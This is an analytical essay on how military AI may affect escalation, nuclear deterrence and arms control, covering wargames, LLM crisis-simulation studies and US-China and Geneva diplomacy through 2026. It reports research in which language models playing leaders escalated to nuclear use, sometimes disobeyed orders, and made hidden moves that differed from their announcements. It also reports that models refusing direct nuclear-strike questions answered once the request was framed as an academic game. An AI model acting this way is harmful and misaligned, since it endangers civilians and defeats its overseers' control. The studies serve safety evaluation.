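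Kempkey and colleagues note that none of the Cold War's proxy wars grew into a war between the superpowers. They attribute this partly to direct communication, red lines that both sides understood, and having hours to decide. A superpower could also restrain an ally, or plausibly deny responsibility for what the ally did. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions would make both harder.

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software checks a warning in one minute instead of five, a president has four more minutes to think. Leaders who trust their submarines to survive an attack do not have to respond to a warning at once. Decision time shrinks mainly when a force would lose its weapons by waiting, or when commanders believe that the faster side wins. Hegseth and the Chinese theorists of "intelligentized" warfare both hold that belief, but it is a matter of policy that governments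 can change.

### Autonomous systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. Two fleets of autonomous boats might set off a similar chain of reactions if each had orders to respond to threatening manoeuvres, and nobody would have the authority to stop both fleets the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

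Researchers at RAND, an American institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, saw a version of this in a wargame, where players act as commanders or officials in an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that players set their forces to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down.

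This was a single exploratory game, so it suggests that such a chain of events is possible but can't show how likely it is. Governments can reduce the risk fairly easily by ordering autonomous craft to keep their distance. Breaking Defense reported in March 2024 on a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. The experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

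Uncrewed weapons could also make some crises calmer, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

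None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which type of aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers also supported the result.

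Some real events fit the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

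Lin-Greenberg's drones had human pilots on the ground, so his result does not show how people would react to an autonomous weapon that fired by mistake. Governments may also enter more confrontations when no crew is at risk. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. If drones doubled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each became a war, the overall risk of war would stay the same. The RAND researchers also suggested that uncrewed forces may be worse than crewed ones at deterring an attack.

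### Threats to hidden nuclear forces

AI could combine satellite images, radio signals and other clues to help an enemy find the mobile launchers that carry some of Russia's, China's and North Korea's nuclear missiles. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes workshops that RAND held on this danger in 2017. The resulting report concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". A state that fears losing its missiles might build more of them, or feel pressure to use them early in a crisis.

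A country can attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) studied "entanglement", which arises when nuclear and conventional forces rely on the same systems, such as radars and satellites, or sit close together. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such targets in a war. China and Russia also worry that a conventional American strike could destroy many of their nuclear weapons and that missile defences could then intercept the rest. AI-based targeting would make that fear more plausible. It would also help commanders hit entangled targets quickly, before anyone had considered how the enemy might interpret the attack.

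James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a state could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues also cite his point that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes a war.

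Disarming a nuclear power is very hard because even one missed launcher could destroy a city. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy knows where each one is 95 per cent of the time. If the chances are independent, the enemy knows all 100 positions at once only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and on average it misses five. At 99 per cent, it still misses at least one about 63 per cent of the time. The chances might not be independent, though, since one hacked network could reveal every launcher.

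Fearon may be right about whether a first strike would work but wrong about how frightened leaders behave. A state that owns missile launchers does not know how well its enemy can track them, and it may assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger".

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Soviet leaders had worried since the early Cold War that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s their engineers completed Perimeter, often known in the West as the "dead hand". According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to retaliate passed to a small crew in a deep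 bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

By these accounts, Perimeter was therefore not fully automatic, because people in the bunker still had to act. It may even have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait when a warning looks doubtful. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter the United States. A fault in the sensors or communications could also have left the decision to a few junior officers.

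A false alarm in 1983 showed how much could depend on one person's judgement. On the night of 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov could not have launched a nuclear attack himself, but the people who could decide to do so would have had only minutes.

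Better software might have recognised the reflections, but engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so they would have to rely on simulations. Petrov also used general knowledge about how an enemy would behave, which software built to classify satellite images would not have.

AI could influence a nuclear decision without any connection to the weapons, by advising people on whether to escalate, as RAND pointed out in a paper on AI and nuclear war. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that such advice would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. The effect depends on what the advice actually replaces. Tired officials can also misread an opponent, and a second opinion could help if they knew when to distrust it.

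Some nuclear weapons have to operate autonomously after launch. RAND described Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo now known as Poseidon, which would cross an ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour while avoiding defences by itself. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody could easily guide or recall it. At that speed, a 6,000-kilometre journey would take two and a half days, so the weapon suits retaliation better than a surprise attack.

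Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Fear of a rival's decisive lead

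A state may also start a preventive war, which it fights now because it expects to be much weaker later. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was months away from a superintelligence that could disarm them, they might see waiting as more dangerous than attacking. American leaders might reason the same way about China. Both countries' interest in Taiwan's chip factories would make such a crisis worse.

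Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or may not know whether an attack would stop the programme. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless would also be an extraordinary risk. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

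*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning this fear into a source of stability. It calls the approach "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They could start by covertly interfering with a model's training, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. The expectation of sabotage would deter each state from making such a bid.

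Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, replied in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

States would struggle to know when to act, because nobody can say which training run would produce a superintelligence, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A state might act too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or wait until it was too late. Spies could also miss a project that depended on better algorithms rather than a huge new data centre.

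The threatened punishment, sabotage, is also much milder than nuclear retaliation. Suppose a project costs a state 10 units and success would be worth 100. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the expected return is still 20 units, twice the cost, so the state has a reason to try. The threat deters it only if sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time, or if the state fears that the conflict will spread. A nuclear first strike is a much worse gamble, because the attacker could lose its cities if the strike failed.

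Supporters can reply that even if sabotage deters no one, repeated attacks could delay a project while governments negotiate. But the targeted country could mistake an attack on a data centre that also served its armed forces for the start of a war and retaliate, which would be inadvertent escalation.

### Language models as national leaders

Military staff already use language models, which in a crisis might help write the options that a president sees. Several research groups have had models play a national leader to learn what the models would recommend.

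In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented nations for two simulated weeks, choosing actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but all five models showed statistically significant escalation at first. Some of it was sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. Stronger reasoning did not prevent it, and models sometimes disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. The models named in both studies are now out of date.

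Neither result shows whether people would have been more restrained. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The game was an imagined clash between the United States and China over Taiwan, without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

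#### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

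In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

| Model | Share of its games with tactical nuclear use | With a threat of strategic nuclear attack | With all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
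| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level in two games, but only because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action it had chosen. A test without deadlines would have made this model look much safer than it was.

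Several features of the game pushed the players towards escalation. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and could only make a move more violent. The instructions described one of the leaders as inclined to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the present opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledged that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

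#### Goals, wording and repetition

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a different result at first. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

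League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game, rather than a tendency in the models, may cause much of the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the models' training text, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, so they could not determine the cause. They propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

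In the largest of these experiments, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 expert-written situations rather than having the models play a game. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese ones: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. In situations about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

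When asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea but in 10 per cent when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. GLM and DeepSeek were the most likely to recommend nuclear options and ERNIE was the least likely. All three are Chinese, so Chinese origin did not explain the results.

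GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and this test, so comparing its results helps to explain why the two look so different. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave each player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 used one in 64 per cent of Payne's games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's players faced an opponent who fought back, in a contest that one side would win.

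In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but took part when Touchent presented the strike as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a simple safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a military planning exercise.

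### What such games can show

None of these experiments can show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have nothing to check the results against. Real leaders have advisers, voters and families, and they can ask for more information or do nothing. Lin-Greenberg warns that people may take more risks in a game because nothing real is at stake.

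League and Dawson point out that running a model thousands of times gives a more precise picture of that model, including its biases, but does not show whether people would act the same way. The model may also be repeating history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Games are more useful for comparisons. Lin-Greenberg changed only the aircraft, and Touchent only the language, so the differences they found probably came from those changes. A test can also show that a particular model gives unstable advice, which is a good reason not to rely on that model in a crisis. But the result applies only to the version and instructions tested. A military system with secret documents, other software and a person checking the output might behave quite differently.

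Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers, so their study cannot show whether recommending nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of cases is unusually aggressive. The next step would be to give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

### Could AI calm a crisis?

States sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, so better information could prevent some wars. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that writers who fear AI-driven escalation have neglected this effect. AI could help officials notice that a supposed mobilisation is a routine exercise, or check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and reasoning errors that distort human decisions.

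CSIS tested part of its argument in early 2023 with 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played advisers to Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had adopted AI. In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

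This experiment is too narrow to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory. The groups differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI, and CSIS did not compare a crisis involving AI with one without it. With only 29 players, CSIS could also have missed a real difference between the groups. CSIS did conclude that not knowing about an enemy's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun, though still below the nuclear level.

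Some players worried that Purple's automated warning system might misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack. They thought this unlikely, because wars are rare and a system trained on past events would usually predict something less serious. That would reduce false alarms but might also cause the system to miss a real attack.

It is unclear whether less emotion would make a crisis safer. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in 1962, and that language models discuss nuclear war without that fear. Lin-Greenberg, however, expected anger over dead crews to make retaliation more likely.

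The evidence is inconclusive on whether AI makes escalation more or less likely overall. Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably increase the danger by adding to the pressure to escalate and making crises harder to calm, but they accept that better tools for managing crises could limit the effect. Rendall and colleagues think the consequences of the most advanced AI are very hard to predict. The effect of better information also depends on what it reveals. A system that tracks mobile missiles can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to launch, but it also shows that government where to strike.

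## Agreements and other restraints

Many advocates of faster military AI, including Ferguson, think that agreements to limit it are bound to fail. They argue that a state gains by arming whatever its rival does, and that nobody would catch it cheating because inspectors can't count copies of a program as they count missiles, so a government that kept its word would fall behind.

Whether this is right depends on what the agreement covers. States have much more to gain by cheating on some limits than on others, and some kinds of cheating are much easier to detect.

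### When holding back pays

In this argument, military AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of numbers in the tables below gives the result for the United States first and China second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face this dilemma over military AI, because they want responsible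 limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

The trust dilemma is a more hopeful game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

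Racing against a rival that holds back now has a payoff of 3 instead of 4, so a state races only out of fear that the other will race. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that China will hold back too.

Limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions are probably closer to a stag hunt, or even easier to agree on. A government has little to gain from letting software launch its missiles, because a malfunction could destroy its own country. It would usually want a person in charge even if its rival relied on a machine. The main exception is a government that fears an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

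Limits on drones are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. An army that gave up terminal guidance while its enemy kept it would lose far more of its drones to jamming. A faulty drone is also unlikely to cause a disaster for both sides.

A fair chance of catching cheats can turn even a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors discover three out of four cases of cheating in time for the honest state to start racing as well, both states get 1 in those cases. A cheat can then expect 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. In this example, catching half of all cheating is enough to remove the gain from it.

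This works only if the honest state can still catch up after it discovers the cheating. It probably could in drones, where a lead seldom lasts, but it might not if a rival had secretly built a superintelligence that could disarm it at once.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement can limit large computing sites and other things that leave traces, or the way armed forces behave in public, without limiting software directly.

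The large data centres that train the strongest models are the easiest to find. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

It is harder to know what the chips inside are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would also keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat short parts of the run to check that the log was accurate. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site had been used to break the rules, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

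Such checks could support a limit on training very large models, but they would do little to restrict most weapons, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. A state might also get around the checks by building a secret data centre or finding a training method that needs less computing power.

Test records are more sensitive. If an army revealed that its target recognition worked badly over snow, its enemy would know when to attack. States could more safely share their test methods, such as how many trials they require and how they test a system against deception. But a state that knew its rival's methods still could not be sure the rival had followed them.

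It is hardest to check whether a person approved an attack. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states record what the operator saw and did in each attack, then calculate a "hash" of the recording and give it to an international body. A hash is a short code that does not reveal what a file contains but would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If someone later questioned the attack, the state could release the recording, and the hash would show that nobody had edited it since the hash was calculated.

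The method has two gaps. A state could leave out its worst attacks, although investigators might notice a strike for which it had deposited no hash. A recording also can't prove that the operator thought about the decision. Officers who approve hundreds of targets a day may click through them without checking.

States can check one another's conduct without access to one another's software. A navy can see how close a drone boat comes to its ships, regardless of the program steering it. Rules about distance, warning signals and no-go areas are therefore easier to enforce than rules about how a machine makes decisions.

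Good verification does not guarantee an agreement. The United States and Russia have known for decades how to count each other's missiles. Even so, Russia refused American inspections in 2022, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance with a ban.

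### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement was narrow and included no way to verify compliance. It did not cover software that warns of an attack or advises a president. Neither government had much reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so both probably gave up little. But the statement showed that the United States and China could agree on a limit to military AI while competing over nearly everything else.

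After Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording but still uses "AI".

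Neither statement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A cyberattack by a criminal using a Chinese model, a drone boat that rams a ship, and a model that escapes its developer's control would each require different experts.

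Most of the officials in charge of the US-China AI talks have come from economic ministries. China's commerce ministry said the first talks took place as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). However, American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American work on the channel. Finance officials can discuss how companies test their models, but they do not command the military forces that might clash in the Taiwan Strait.

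A separate military agreement may therefore matter more. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details.

#### The Shenzhen understanding

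Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on limits to military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the limits in two ways, first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

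The first version would cover every strike by a drone that chooses its own target. The second might cover only the start of a war or a large attack, which would leave both countries free to use autonomous drones once a person had ordered the operation. Bessent later repeated the narrower version, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. American policy already allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the narrower version would require little or no change.

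The official Chinese account confirms neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention weapons or military decisions. Xinhua's Korean edition adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was.

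Neither government has published a text of the understanding. A week after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, still found no explanation from either side of how it would work. The two leaders agreed to write an action plan for their wider relationship and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Unless the plan or a later statement repeats the words about military operations, the understanding is known only from one American official's account of a conversation.

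Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. He also said American companies had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls four days before the interview. These positions are compatible. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built more missiles while agreeing on how their ships should behave at sea. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He is therefore more likely to accept rules that do not slow American developers.

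#### Russia's absence

Russia is not part of any of these understandings, but for some of them that matters little. A rule about how American and Chinese drone boats approach each other in the Pacific, for example, requires agreement only between those two navies, so Russia's absence is no reason to delay it.

The three-way rivalry matters much more for limits on the weapons themselves. An autonomous drone that the United States builds for a war over Taiwan could also fight Russia in Europe. If Washington gave it up because of a promise to China, American forces would also lack it against Russia, which already uses some drones that can reportedly choose their own targets. American officials would certainly wonder, and China might too, whether Russian experience with such drones would reach the Chinese army anyway.

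The gap is most serious for nuclear weapons, given the size of Russia's arsenal and its history of automation, from Perimeter to the Poseidon torpedo. Washington and Moscow could affirm human control over their weapons without China's help, and they already have a hotline and an agreement to announce missile launches. The United States could offer Russia the same statement that Biden and Xi agreed on.

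### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main talks that include all three countries take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It has protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

In 1995, CCW members agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used such lasers widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined it. The protocol is an encouraging precedent, but few commanders think they can do without drones. Blinding lasers were easier to give up because armies had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

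Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week. Løvold supports a treaty and plainly regards the result as a defeat, but he gives the most detailed account of the drafting.

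| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
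| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text commits states to very little. A group of government experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend what form it should take. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. In the meantime, the text does not require any country to stop building or using any weapon. Any member can also block the draft or its adoption as a protocol.

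Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" probably mattered more than losing "negotiate", because a mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly used that verb in a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But that committee was told to produce a convention, while the Geneva experts do not know whether they are writing a treaty.

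Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward. He has a point, since under their previous instructions, from 2023, the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument", and they are now supposed to write the whole instrument. But getting this far took more than ten years of discussion, and autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in the meantime.

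#### What each government wanted

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. These laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions before striking. Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it said that humanitarian concerns had to be balanced against states' defence interests. It blocked the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations, though this may have been an excuse to refuse.

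The United States preferred voluntary rules to immediate treaty prohibitions. Løvold reports that American diplomats helped weaken the text, both at the conference and at an expert meeting in September, but he attributes the final objections to the word "negotiate" to Russia. The American position also fits a wider policy of rejecting international control of AI, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, stated at the UN in September 2025.

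China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapons. One criterion was that the weapon could not be stopped once it was switched on, so any weapon that could be shut off would be exempt. In 2022 China suggested separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which would remain subject to the laws of war.

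China was not one of the seven states that led the push in November, and neither Løvold nor Jurist names it among those that resisted. China could let Russia and the United States take the blame for an outcome that also left its own programmes unrestricted.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count partway through the conference. Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 were "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. If all 98 were members of the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. Either way, a clear majority was willing to go further than the final text.

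### Summits and UN votes

Outside Geneva, governments have met three times since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits produce voluntary principles, and support for these has shrunk. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not.

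At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It was not binding, and it asked states to share information about their oversight only where national security allowed. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign, so the countries that did not sign did not necessarily object to the principles.

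The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for work towards rules on autonomous weapons. Its resolutions are not binding, but no state can veto them. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first such resolution, including the United States. Russia voted against it and China abstained. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it.

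In 2025 the same committee approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions and the United States and Russia opposed. The United States had affirmed human control over nuclear weapons a year earlier, so its vote is not good evidence that it wants to automate them. Nuclear powers often resist letting other states tell them how to manage their arsenals, even when they agree with much of the advice.

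### The case for a treaty, with or without the great powers

Campaigners want binding law because they think existing law was written for human decisions. A commander has to judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and a drone cannot make that judgement by matching shapes. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may also be unclear whether to blame the commander, the operator or the programmer. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would limit the others, for example by restricting where and for how long they can attack.

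Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, argued after the conference that delay was dangerous because armies were already using the technology. Her argument is stronger now than when the talks began, because armies become harder to persuade once they have bought a weapon and trained with it.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments tired of negotiating by consensus have done this twice, with a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and another against cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, China and Russia joined neither. The landmine treaty still had some effect on countries outside it, since most of the trade in these mines ended and the United States almost stopped using them.

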